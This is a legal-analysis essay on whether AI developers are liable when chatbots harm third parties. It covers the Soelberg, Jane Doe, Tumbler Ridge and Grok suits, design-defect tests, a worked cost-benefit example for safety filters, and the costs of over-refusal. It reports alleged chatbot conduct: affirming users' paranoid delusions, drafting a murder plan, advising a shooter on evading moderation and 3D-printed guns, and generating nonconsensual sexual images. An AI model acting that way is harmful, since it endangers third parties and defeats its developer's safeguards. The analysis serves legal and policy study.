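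The Soelberg litigation is more about ChatGPT's alleged encouragement than about information it provided. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs, including that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. Soelberg's estate has filed a separate suit in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that suit in April 2026 because, Courthouse News reports, he doubted that the state case would resolve it.

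Seeborg reasoned that a model might encourage delusions leading to violence against others without encouraging self-harm in the same way, or the reverse. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his conclusion that the two questions are "not necessarily coextensive". The distinction makes technical sense, since a developer can train a model to spot suicidal users and still miss the danger of agreeing with a paranoid one. Adams's estate also has the simpler position because it does not have to explain away any choice she made, whereas OpenAI can blame Soelberg for the murder when his own estate sues. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective.

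A North Carolina suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman's false beliefs that her husband abused her and meant to leave her penniless in a divorce. The chatbot then allegedly drew up a "personalized plan" for her to murder him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the transcript supports this, OpenAI could hardly compare its product to fertiliser, because a plan to kill a particular person is not general information. A request for help getting away with murder also has no innocent reading, unless the user disguised it, for instance as fiction. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations yet.

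### When the developer has been warned about a user

A developer usually knows that some users are dangerous but not which ones. Its legal position is much worse once its own staff or a frightened victim has identified a particular user as dangerous.

A woman known in court as Jane Doe alleges in a California suit that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and threaten her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) alleges that he came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had cured sleep apnoea and that the medical industry was out to get him. ChatGPT allegedly told him that Doe was manipulative and produced dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. He allegedly also used it to encode a death threat.

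According to the application, OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after its safety systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. In November, Doe sent OpenAI a notice naming him as her stalker and asking it to ban him permanently. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, took no action that she could see. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

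Doe went to court within days. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer order, and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reply OpenAI allegedly sent Doe in November, unless by "the situation" the company meant only the man's release from custody.

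In deciding whether to grant a temporary order of this kind, a California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side might suffer, so the order is not a ruling that OpenAI owed Doe a duty. Blocking one account that OpenAI had already suspended did the company almost no harm. Still, the order shows that a court needs to require only a small step from a developer when the dangerous user has been identified.

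Doe's negligence claim relies on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer directed a driver to stop in the middle of a highway, where a truck hit the car. California's Supreme Court held that the duty of care includes not exposing people to unreasonable danger from someone else's foreseeable conduct. OpenAI has a good answer to part of her case in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), where the same court confirmed that a defendant generally need not protect people from others unless it helped create the danger or has a special relationship with one of those involved. Doe can respond that OpenAI gave the man his account back and that ChatGPT then produced more material for him to use against her. If she proves this, *Lugtu* seems to fit better. Her claim that OpenAI should have warned her is harder to support, because silence alone did not put her in danger.

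#### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting will test the duty to warn more directly. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she got around the ban by opening a second account.

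The litigation has grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. One complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. The company replies that its reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

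In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also gives the company's account of the conversations, which is that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a run of cautious answers in the autumn of 2025, she complained about the newer version and said she would use another company's model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. *Mother Jones* found that ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), on making 3D-printed guns.

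The comparison to a therapist helps OpenAI because California's Supreme Court has limited the reasoning behind the therapist's duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student told a psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could readily identify, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood if released, and he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because he had not threatened anyone in particular.

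If Van Rootselaar named no one, *Thompson* favours OpenAI. Doe's case is closer to *Tarasoff* because she told the company who was threatening whom, but a chatbot user's relationship with the developer is not clearly the same as a patient's with a therapist. A therapist treats each patient and is trained to judge whether people are dangerous. OpenAI has a great deal of text about each heavy user, but for most users no person has considered it.

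The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, but this claim looks weaker than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies whose services Islamic State had used, because the companies had provided a general service and had not consciously taken part in the group's attack. A chatbot that writes a tailored answer does more than a platform that hosts a post, but aiding and abetting still requires a culpable state of mind. OpenAI can plausibly say that it did not want the shooter to succeed, since its model refused her 1,800 times.

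No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty. OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the cases under the province's law. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the parties could not keep the conversations quoted in the complaints wholly secret. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. The ruling matters for the dispute over duty because OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

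#### What a warning should require

After a warning about a user, a developer could have a duty to stop answering him, keep him from coming back, or tell somebody else. The case for liability is strongest if the developer keeps answering, because it then resembles a shop that sells more ammunition to a customer it has already thrown out for making threats. Stopping is a small burden, at least where the developer has good evidence.

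Keeping a banned user from returning is harder. Van Rootselaar's second account shows that a ban does little if the user can sign up again. A developer could block accounts that share payment details or a device with the old one, but someone determined to return could change both. To enforce a ban reliably, a developer would have to check every user's identity, whereas OpenAI now uses its strictest checks mainly for biologists and security specialists.

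A duty to tell the police carries the greatest risk for innocent people. If OpenAI's systems wrongly flagged one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users as possible attackers, and OpenAI had to report every flag, the police would receive the names of about 900 innocent people a week. Some would be novelists, and others people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone. A narrower duty, limited to cases where a trained reviewer finds a serious threat to identifiable people, would avoid much of this harm. It might also not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, depending on what is in the logs.

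After the shooting, OpenAI promised in a letter to the Canadian government to strengthen its procedure for referring users to the police and to set up direct contacts with police. Doe's lawyers quote the letter. A voluntary promise does not automatically create a duty to every possible victim, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that such referrals are impractical.

Mistakes by the company, such as the alleged decision to restore one man's account, support a negligence claim more than a product liability claim. To prove that the model itself was defective, a plaintiff has to look at its design, including what it was built to do when a conversation turned dangerous.

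## How the design-defect tests apply to a missed refusal

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, they ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design. The consumer-expectations test works badly when the user wanted the harmful answer and used it to hurt somebody else. The risk-utility test works better, but it requires jurors to put a value on answers to the honest questions that a stricter model would refuse.

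### What an ordinary consumer expects

The consumer-expectations test comes from comment i to section 402A of the Second Restatement. Under that comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if the danger exceeds what "the ordinary consumer who purchases it" would contemplate, given common knowledge about such products. The drafters wanted to clarify that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective merely because they carry well-known health risks.

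The Supreme Court of California set out two alternative tests for design defects in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when his load seemed to tip. Other workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber hit him. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or outriggers, the extending arms that steady some cranes. The court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers.

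The Supreme Court of California narrowed the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro. She blamed a front wheel that had collapsed backwards and crushed the floor up into her feet. The court thought an ordinary driver would have no idea how a car's frame should behave in such a collision, so the jurors should only have weighed the design's risks against its benefits. It let her $1.65 million award stand because allowing them to use the consumer-expectations test as well had probably not affected the verdict. Since then, California judges have had to reserve that test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience.

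The consumer-expectations test can apply to a language model even though few people understand how one works. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the standard jury instruction on the test, quote rulings that a complex product can fail so badly that anyone can see the defect. In *Akers v. Kelly* (1985), a loading-dock plate flew apart hours after a forklift had struck it. The appeals court imagined a juror thinking, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." A parent who learned that a chatbot had helped a fourteen-year-old plan his suicide would probably react in much the same way, without needing to understand the technology.

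A sophisticated jailbreak is different because ordinary users have no settled view on how many hours a model should withstand an expert attacker, or whether it should detect a false claim to be a security consultant. In such a case, a California judge should probably not let the jury apply the consumer-expectations test.

Both sides have good reason to contest that decision, because once the test applies, the developer cannot defend its design with expert evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. A California appeals court wrote in *Chavez v. Glock* (2012) that a product may fail this test "even if the benefits of the design outweigh the risks". The developer therefore could not justify its design by showing that its model answers honest questions that a stricter model would refuse.

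In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California refused to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce the maker's responsibility. It had already allowed a claim over a lawn mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. A developer might argue that people no longer expect much of chatbots because their failures are so often in the news. If that argument defeats a claim based on consumer expectations, a plaintiff in California can still argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. In a state that uses only the consumer-expectations test, the bad publicity could help the developer.

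### When the user wanted the harmful answer

If a man asks a chatbot to help him plan a shooting and it does, it has done what he wanted. A court that considers only his expectations would find no defect, even though the people he shot had good reason to expect better. Ramakrishnan calls such results "actively perverse". In *Gaines-Tabb*, the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing lost their product claim partly because the court considered what farmers expected of fertiliser.

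In *Horst v. Deere & Co.* (2009), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this approach even though the injured person was a bystander. Michael Horst was mowing in reverse when he ran over his two-year-old son, who lost both feet. The mower stopped its blades in reverse unless the driver pressed an override switch, and Horst had pressed it despite reading the warnings. The family asked for a test based on what an ordinary bystander would expect, arguing that bystanders know less about a product and never see its warnings. The court held that a bystander could sue, but that jurors had to judge the danger by the expectations of an ordinary user, who would know what the override did.

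Wisconsin's legislature replaced that test by statute in 2011, but the reasoning would hurt third parties in any state that adopted it. Many chatbot users know that jailbreaks exist, so a developer could argue that a successful jailbreak did not surprise those users, just as the danger of mowing backwards did not surprise Horst.

California's rule is more favorable to third parties. In *Demara v. Raymond* (2017), a forklift case that the Judicial Council of California quotes, an appeals court said a product's users include "anyone whose injury was 'reasonably foreseeable'". Jurors also consider the expectations of a hypothetical reasonable consumer, so the attacker's wishes are irrelevant. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes surely expects it not to help a stranger plan a shooting.

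That is probably the best argument for using the test in third-party cases, but it stretches the test's purpose. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California justified the test by saying that consumers "govern their own conduct by these expectations". A driver decides how to drive partly by what she expects of her brakes, but a shopper in a mall doesn't base any decisions on what a chatbot will refuse to tell the people around her.

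Geistfeld still defends the test in *Situating Bystanders Within Strict Products Liability*. He argues that injuries to bystanders help show where doctrines based on consumer choice should stop limiting liability, and that they are not a reason to abandon the test. If courts followed this approach, it would answer Ramakrishnan's objection, because a user's willingness to accept a danger would not count against a bystander's claim. Ramakrishnan is open to a test based on everyone's legitimate expectations of safety, but doubts that American courts or legislatures have much interest in adopting one.

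Suits over Grok, xAI's chatbot, illustrate the problem unusually clearly. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* describes the complaint that Ashley St. Clair filed against xAI in New York in January 2026, claiming that Grok is a defective product. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her at other users' request and kept doing so after promising her it would stop. A class action in California makes similar claims.

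New York's definition of a design defect refers to a product condition "not reasonably contemplated by the ultimate consumer". The people who typed the prompts contemplated exactly those images. Even if the court considers ordinary users instead, xAI can point out that Grok openly offered a "spicy mode". St. Clair has a much better argument under the part of the test that compares the product's usefulness with its danger, because it is hard to name a legitimate benefit of undressing a real person without her consent.

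### Weighing risks against benefits

The Third Restatement largely abandons consumer expectations as a separate test for design. Henderson and Twerski, who helped make that choice as the volume's reporters, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own, and that most American courts already required proof of a safer design. Clune (2024) replies that critics attack a distorted version of the test, because states that use it have refined it considerably since 1965. Clune would keep both tests. That seems sensible for chatbots, since jurors can judge some failures by common sense, but most third-party cases will depend on weighing risks against benefits.

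Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement defines a design defect and requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls this requirement the most controversial feature of the Institute's work on products.

California asks much less of the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan reprints the state's standard instruction on the subject, CACI 1204. The plaintiff proves that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider:

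- how serious the potential harm is
- how likely it is
- whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture
- what that design would have cost
- what disadvantages it would have had

In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California put this burden on manufacturers because the evidence often concerns technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That is true of AI, since a developer can test a stricter classifier on its own traffic and count the honest requests it would block, while an injured stranger can't. If nobody produces a reliable count, the developer may lose in California, but the plaintiff may lose in a state that follows section 2(b).

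California also lets jurors judge the design with hindsight, so a developer that took reasonable precautions can still lose. If an attacker uses a technique nobody had seen before, the developer can argue under section 2(b) that the risk was unforeseeable, but a California jury can consider what people have learned since. The jury instruction limits this hindsight by having jurors consider whether the safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product.

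### What a safer design would be

A plaintiff could propose a differently trained model, the same model with an added classifier, or the same model with restrictions on who may use it. Some of these proposals would be much easier to prove than others.

A differently trained model is the hardest alternative design to prove because it may not exist. No expert witness can retrain a frontier model to see whether it would have refused. The plaintiff can point to a rival's model instead, as Soule's experts pointed to the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far a loose wheel could travel. General Motors replied that the Mustang's frame did not suit the Camaro's overall design and was not distinctly safer in every kind of crash. An AI developer would reply that the rival's model is less capable or refuses more harmless requests. To answer that, the plaintiff needs results from a test that treats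 both models alike and includes harmful and harmless requests.

An added classifier is much easier to prove. It resembles the outriggers that Barker wanted on his loader, which at least one competitor offered as an optional extra on a taller machine. An expert can run the classifier on the actual conversation to see whether it would have stopped the answer. The expert can also run it on ordinary traffic to count false alarms, as Anthropic did before adopting its newer classifiers. The developer may still object that the classifier did not exist at the time, or that the expert tuned it after reading the conversation it is supposed to catch.

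Restricting access is a powerful safeguard, but it is debatable whether it counts as design. An identity check built into the software probably does. The courts in *Garcia* and *Ameer* allowed design claims over missing checks on users' ages and identities. A staff decision about which customers to admit is harder to describe as part of a product. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a very useful model that nobody can make safe to a private company plainly unfit to use it. He thinks a design claim would be difficult there, because the mistake was the choice of customer. The same goes for a decision to release a model to the public before the operators of critical infrastructure have had time to fix the security flaws it can find.

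A plaintiff may not always need to show that a safer design was possible. Comment e to section 2 leaves room for liability without that showing when a product has very little social value and is very dangerous. A general-purpose model is far too useful to qualify. But a court that treated each feature as a product, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did with social media platforms, might apply the comment to a feature that digitally undresses real people.

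An added classifier is a poor alternative design for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model can switch it off. The plaintiff may have to argue that the safer design was a model available only through the developer's servers. The developer would reply that this is a different product, because many users want a model they can inspect, alter and run privately. Courts have some sympathy with that argument. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a gunman shot a police officer between the front and back panels of his bulletproof vest. A federal appeals court ruled for the maker because a manufacturer does not have to sell only the safest version of a product. But the officer's employer chose that vest for him to wear, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model also puts at risk people who had no part in the choice.

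### A worked example

This example is invented, and no developer has published figures like these for its own service. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. One in every 1,000 answers to malicious requests leads to an injury that costs $5 million, so each such answer costs strangers $5,000 on average. Suppose also that users give up when the chatbot refuses a request.

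The developer could add a filter for $100,000 a month. It would stop 900 of the malicious requests, avoiding $4.5 million in expected injuries, but would also wrongly refuse 0.5 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 4,995. Leaving aside those wrongful refusals, the filter's net benefit to society is $4.4 million. Dividing that by 4,995 shows that the filter is worth having unless the average wrongful refusal does more than about $881 in harm.

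Few refusals cost anywhere near $881, because most users would rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up on something trivial. A developer that left out this filter would have a hard time showing that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

Suppose the developer can make the filter stricter at no extra expense. The stricter filter stops 50 more malicious requests, avoiding $250,000 in injuries, but it wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests instead of 0.5 percent, or 44,955 more. The change is worthwhile only if each of those extra refusals costs less than about $5.56, and a user who loses half an hour of paid work loses more than that.

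| Change in design | Expected injuries avoided, after the cost of the filter | Extra harmless requests refused | Highest average cost of a wrongful refusal at which the change pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no filter to the standard filter | $4,400,000 | 4,995 | $881 |
| From the standard filter to the strict one | $250,000 | 44,955 | $5.56 |
| From no filter to the strict one | $4,650,000 | 49,950 | $93 |

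The last row matters in court because a plaintiff can choose which alternative to propose. Suppose the developer had no filter and a wrongful refusal costs $20. The strict filter is better than no filter, but the standard filter is better than both. If the attacker's request was one of the 50 that only the strict filter would have caught, the plaintiff has to propose the strict filter, because the standard one would not have prevented her injury. The developer would reply that a sensible company would have chosen the standard filter, and that she would still have been injured. The reply seems right, but a jury told only to compare the design on sale with the plaintiff's alternative might reject it.

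The results also depend heavily on the share of malicious answers that lead to injury, which nobody knows. If it is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the standard filter is worth using only if a wrongful refusal costs less than about $70, and the stricter setting only if it costs less than 56 cents. The standard filter still looks like a good idea, but the case for the stricter setting almost disappears. Developers can measure how often their filters make mistakes, but they rarely find out what users do with the answers.

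A developer that does this calculation in an internal memo takes a risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, in part because Ford's managers had weighed lives against the cost of repairs. A developer could fairly say it was protecting its users' access to information as well as its profits, but jurors may see little difference from Ford if the developer also saved $100,000 a month.

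### How much over-refusal should count

Over-refusal matters under the risk-utility test. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California said jurors may consider "adverse consequences to the product and to the consumer" separately from the cost of a safer design. The maker's experts had argued that a seat belt could trap a driver who needed to get out quickly. Jurors can therefore weigh the accidents a safeguard might cause against those it would prevent.

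Refusals can also cause accidents. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. He expects that a developer who had to pay whenever somebody used an answer for self-harm would make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". If a father asks at two in the morning whether a second dose is safe for his feverish child and the model refuses to answer, he may guess wrong.

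Such cases could change the result of the worked example. If one wrongful refusal in 5,000 led to an injury costing $5 million, the average wrongful refusal would cost $1,000, and even the standard filter would do more harm than good. That rate is probably much too high for a filter aimed at weapons or hacking. It is more plausible for one that blocks questions about medicines, where the same fact can save one person and kill another. Developers therefore have a good reason to train their models to answer such questions carefully and watch for signs of distress, instead of refusing the whole subject.

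The benefits lost to over-refusal deserve little or no weight if a more precise safeguard would have avoided most of those losses. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that could make its model less willing to produce pornographic images, which would protect people who never agreed to appear in them but would also block lawful images. A safeguard that refuses only sexual images of identifiable people would block far fewer lawful images. The Grok plaintiffs could propose an even narrower one that blocks such images of a particular person once she has asked the company to stop.

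When an answer is easy to find elsewhere, refusing to give it does little harm to honest users but also does little to stop an attacker. A developer therefore can't consistently tell a jury that its answer was on every search engine and that a refusal would have deprived users of something valuable. Likewise, a plaintiff who argues that a refusal would have stopped the attacker will have trouble arguing that honest users could easily have found the answer elsewhere.

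New Jersey gives over-refusal more weight than California does. Under New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, a maker has a complete defence if every available design that could have prevented the harm would also have made the product much worse at its intended function. The standard filter in the example refuses one harmless request in 200, which hardly impairs a general-purpose chatbot. The strict filter refuses one in 20, and a court might find that this makes the chatbot much worse.

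An average refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on one group. If all 4,995 wrongful refusals fell on biologists who together sent 10,000 requests a month, the standard filter would block about half of those requests. A developer would say that this substantially impairs the product for biologists. The plaintiff could answer that the proper alternative is the filter combined with an identity check, which would restore the biologists' access. That answer is fairly strong in biology and computer security, where OpenAI and Anthropic already vet professionals, but it does not help the father with the sick child, who has no credentials to show.

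The law has no settled way of comparing a user's convenience with a stranger's safety. Adding up everybody's gains and losses, as in the example, gives users and strangers equal weight. Ramakrishnan fears that product liability's concern for consumers will lead courts and developers to favour users, who pay for the product and complain when it refuses. But the opposite bias may well be stronger in practice, because jurors will see the injured plaintiff in person and not the thousands of people whose questions a stricter model would have turned away.

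### When to judge a model that keeps changing

Courts normally judge a product as it was when it left the maker. The jury in Soule had to find that the defect existed when the car left General Motors' possession, and New York courts look at the product's condition "at the time it leaves the seller's hands". *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the 1998 volume, explains that under section 2(b) the safer design must have been available at the time of sale.

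This works for an open-weight model, which leaves the developer's control on the day of its release. But the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it and may change its instructions, classifiers or parameters every week, while the user receives only answers.

Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1. Somebody posts a new jailbreak online on March 10, an attacker uses it on March 20, and the developer blocks it on March 27. If the court judges the design as of March 1, the developer can say that nobody knew of the technique and no filter for it existed. If the court chooses March 20, the question is whether the developer could reasonably have fixed the problem in the ten days after the jailbreak was posted.

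It is better to judge a model's design as of the date of the answer than the date of release. Otherwise, a developer could release a careful model, loosen its safeguards a week later and insist that the court look only at the original. The usual rule also exists because a carmaker can't improve a car it has already sold, whereas the developer of a hosted model can improve it for every user at once. Judging each answer by the version that produced it would not require instant repairs. Ten days might be enough to add a classifier but far too short to retrain a model, and jurors could consider that when assessing feasibility.

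Developers may object that this turns a judgement about a product into a judgement about how quickly a company reacts, which is a question of negligence. Ramakrishnan would largely agree. He argues that releasing a hosted model is a continuous activity and that "design" covers only part of what can go wrong. The objection is partly sound, but the lack of a classifier is still a feature of the product the attacker used on March 20.

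California already lets a plaintiff sue a maker that learned of a danger after the sale and negligently failed to recall or retrofit the product (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1223. Negligence*, 2025). An update to a hosted model reaches every user immediately, whereas recalls are expensive for carmakers. The claim may be almost useless against the developer of an open-weight model, who can publish a safer version but can't retrieve the old copies.

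Frequent updates also affect what evidence juries hear. When a developer fixes a weakness after an injury, the plaintiff will want to use the fix to show that it was possible all along. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), where the maker had later switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes, California's highest court allowed evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases. Federal courts generally exclude it as proof of a defect, but may admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the maker disputes this. Jurors could therefore hear about a patch in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco but not in a federal trial over the Florida State University shooting.

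Someone must also preserve the version of the model that gave the answer. In *Soule*, a salvage dealer threw away the damaged floor panel, then repaired and resold the car, so the experts had to argue partly from photographs. With a hosted model, the developer may hold the only copy, including the classifier settings and hidden instructions in force that day. Even a perfect copy may not repeat the answer, because models usually generate text with some randomness. An expert would have to run the conversation many times and report how often the model refused. If it refused 98 times out of 100, the parties would dispute whether the harmful answer was a rare accident or the result of a flaw in every user's copy.

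## Whether a missed refusal should bring liability without fault

If a model misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests, one million such requests produce 1,000 missed refusals. No developer has eliminated missed refusals, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can. Some will therefore injure people even if the developer takes every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, those people bear their own losses, while under strict liability the developer pays. Because the main test for a design defect is close to negligence, a plaintiff who wants liability without fault must rely on the law on malfunctions, the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, or a new statute.

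### A tax on imperfect safeguards

Section 3 of the Third Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, without proof of exactly what went wrong. One of its illustrations is a nearly new blender that shatters while its owner is making a milkshake. A product malfunctions in this sense when it fails to do what its maker manifestly intended. In work published in July 2026, Geistfeld objects that this definition makes every miss by an AI safeguard a malfunction, even one that nobody could have prevented. He calls the result a "perfection tax" because the developer pays for each failure of a measure it adopted to reduce harm.

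The table shows how the tax would work for 1,000,000 harmful requests. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to an injury costing $5 million.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered | Expected cost of injuries | Amount owed for departing from the developer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | $0 |
| Misses 1% | 10,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
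| Misses 0.1% | 1,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Misses 0.01% | 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A developer that never tried to stop harmful answers owes nothing under this theory, because its model worked as intended. It would still face a design claim, which would probably be strong. A developer that has a safeguard owes less as the safeguard improves. This liability therefore discourages developers from adopting a safeguard or stating its purpose, but not from improving one they already have.

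A court could avoid the problem by defining the intended design more narrowly. In *Ledesma*, the Texas Supreme Court required the plaintiff to show a deviation from Ford's specifications. A classifier's specifications include its parameters and threshold, so a classifier that lets through a request scoring below the threshold meets them exactly. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a model's misbehaviour is a manufacturing defect, because the flaw is in every copy. The perfection tax becomes a danger if a plaintiff persuades a judge to treat a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec as the intended design.

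Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of the Second Restatement. Building on research by Michael Green, another legal scholar, Geistfeld argues that the section rests on a tort-law warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations, although lawyers widely assume that its drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. The seller can't disclaim this warranty, and the injured person need not have bought anything from the seller. Under this approach, a safeguard would malfunction only if it performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a safeguard to remove every risk, so one missed refusal would not by itself prove a malfunction.

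### When the victim never saw the warning

A warning that a chatbot's medical advice can be wrong makes sense for a user who reads it before asking about her medicine. A warning makes much less sense for a passer-by whom an attacker shoots with a chatbot's help. Comment j to section 402A protects a seller who gives a warning if the product is safe for people who follow it. The passer-by cannot follow a warning that appeared on the attacker's screen, and the attacker does not want to follow it.

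If the warning counts against a third-party victim, a developer can reduce its liability to strangers by warning its customers. That would fit poorly with Geistfeld's own work on bystanders, which treats injuries to them as a reason to limit doctrines based on consumer choice. If the warning does not count, the court has to decide what strangers expect of a safeguard. If they expect it never to fail, the developer again faces the perfection tax. If they expect it to be reasonably good, jurors will end up weighing risks against benefits, as they would in an ordinary design claim. This last approach seems the most sensible, but it means that Geistfeld's remedy adds little when the victim is a third party.

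Another way to limit strict liability is to reserve it for failures that nearly everyone would recognise. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, *Products Liability 2.0* separates malfunctions from design defects. In malfunction cases, consumers have "clear and settled expectations" of the product. The article justifies strict liability in these cases by arguing that consumers can't make manufacturers meet those expectations through contracts or careful shopping. A stranger harmed by an attacker is in an even weaker position, because she has no say in which chatbot the attacker uses. People probably have a settled expectation that a chatbot will refuse an undisguised request for help with a school shooting, but not about how it should answer the shopkeeper's question about theft.

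### Weil's case for making developers pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger. If flying rubble hits a neighbour or the tiger bites one, the person responsible has to pay, however careful he was. Weil wants the same rule for AI, including when someone misuses it.

Weil objects that courts in negligence cases ask only narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects them to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing, and someone then jailbreaks the model to run a massive internet scam, he thinks OpenAI is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.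 Sometimes the responsible course is to delay a release until better safeguards exist, but he doubts that a negligence suit would examine whether the company should have waited. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful because he thinks negligence can require a stronger justification for releasing a more dangerous model. They disagree partly about what judges will do, and very few judges have yet had to rule on such a claim.

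Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability is easier to apply because the court does not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. It also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence mostly rewards them for adopting established ones. The economist Steven Shavell (2018) notes that people who must pay for all the harm they cause will also do less of a dangerous activity, as well as doing it more carefully. A developer might, for example, withhold a risky capability.

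The case for liability without fault is strongest when the people harmed are third parties. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, notes that users who are harmed can switch to a competitor, which gives developers some reason to protect them. Third parties can't put that pressure on developers. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he considers a model that one company trains, a second fine-tunes and a third sells. Each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable. In some states, the victim could collect the full sum from any one of the liable companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

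Liability without regard to care still seems to give developers a financial incentive to prevent ordinary harms. In the table, a developer that cuts its safeguard's miss rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent saves $45 million. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, argued instead that such liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. The incentive does weaken once the damage exceeds what a company and its insurers could pay. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion.

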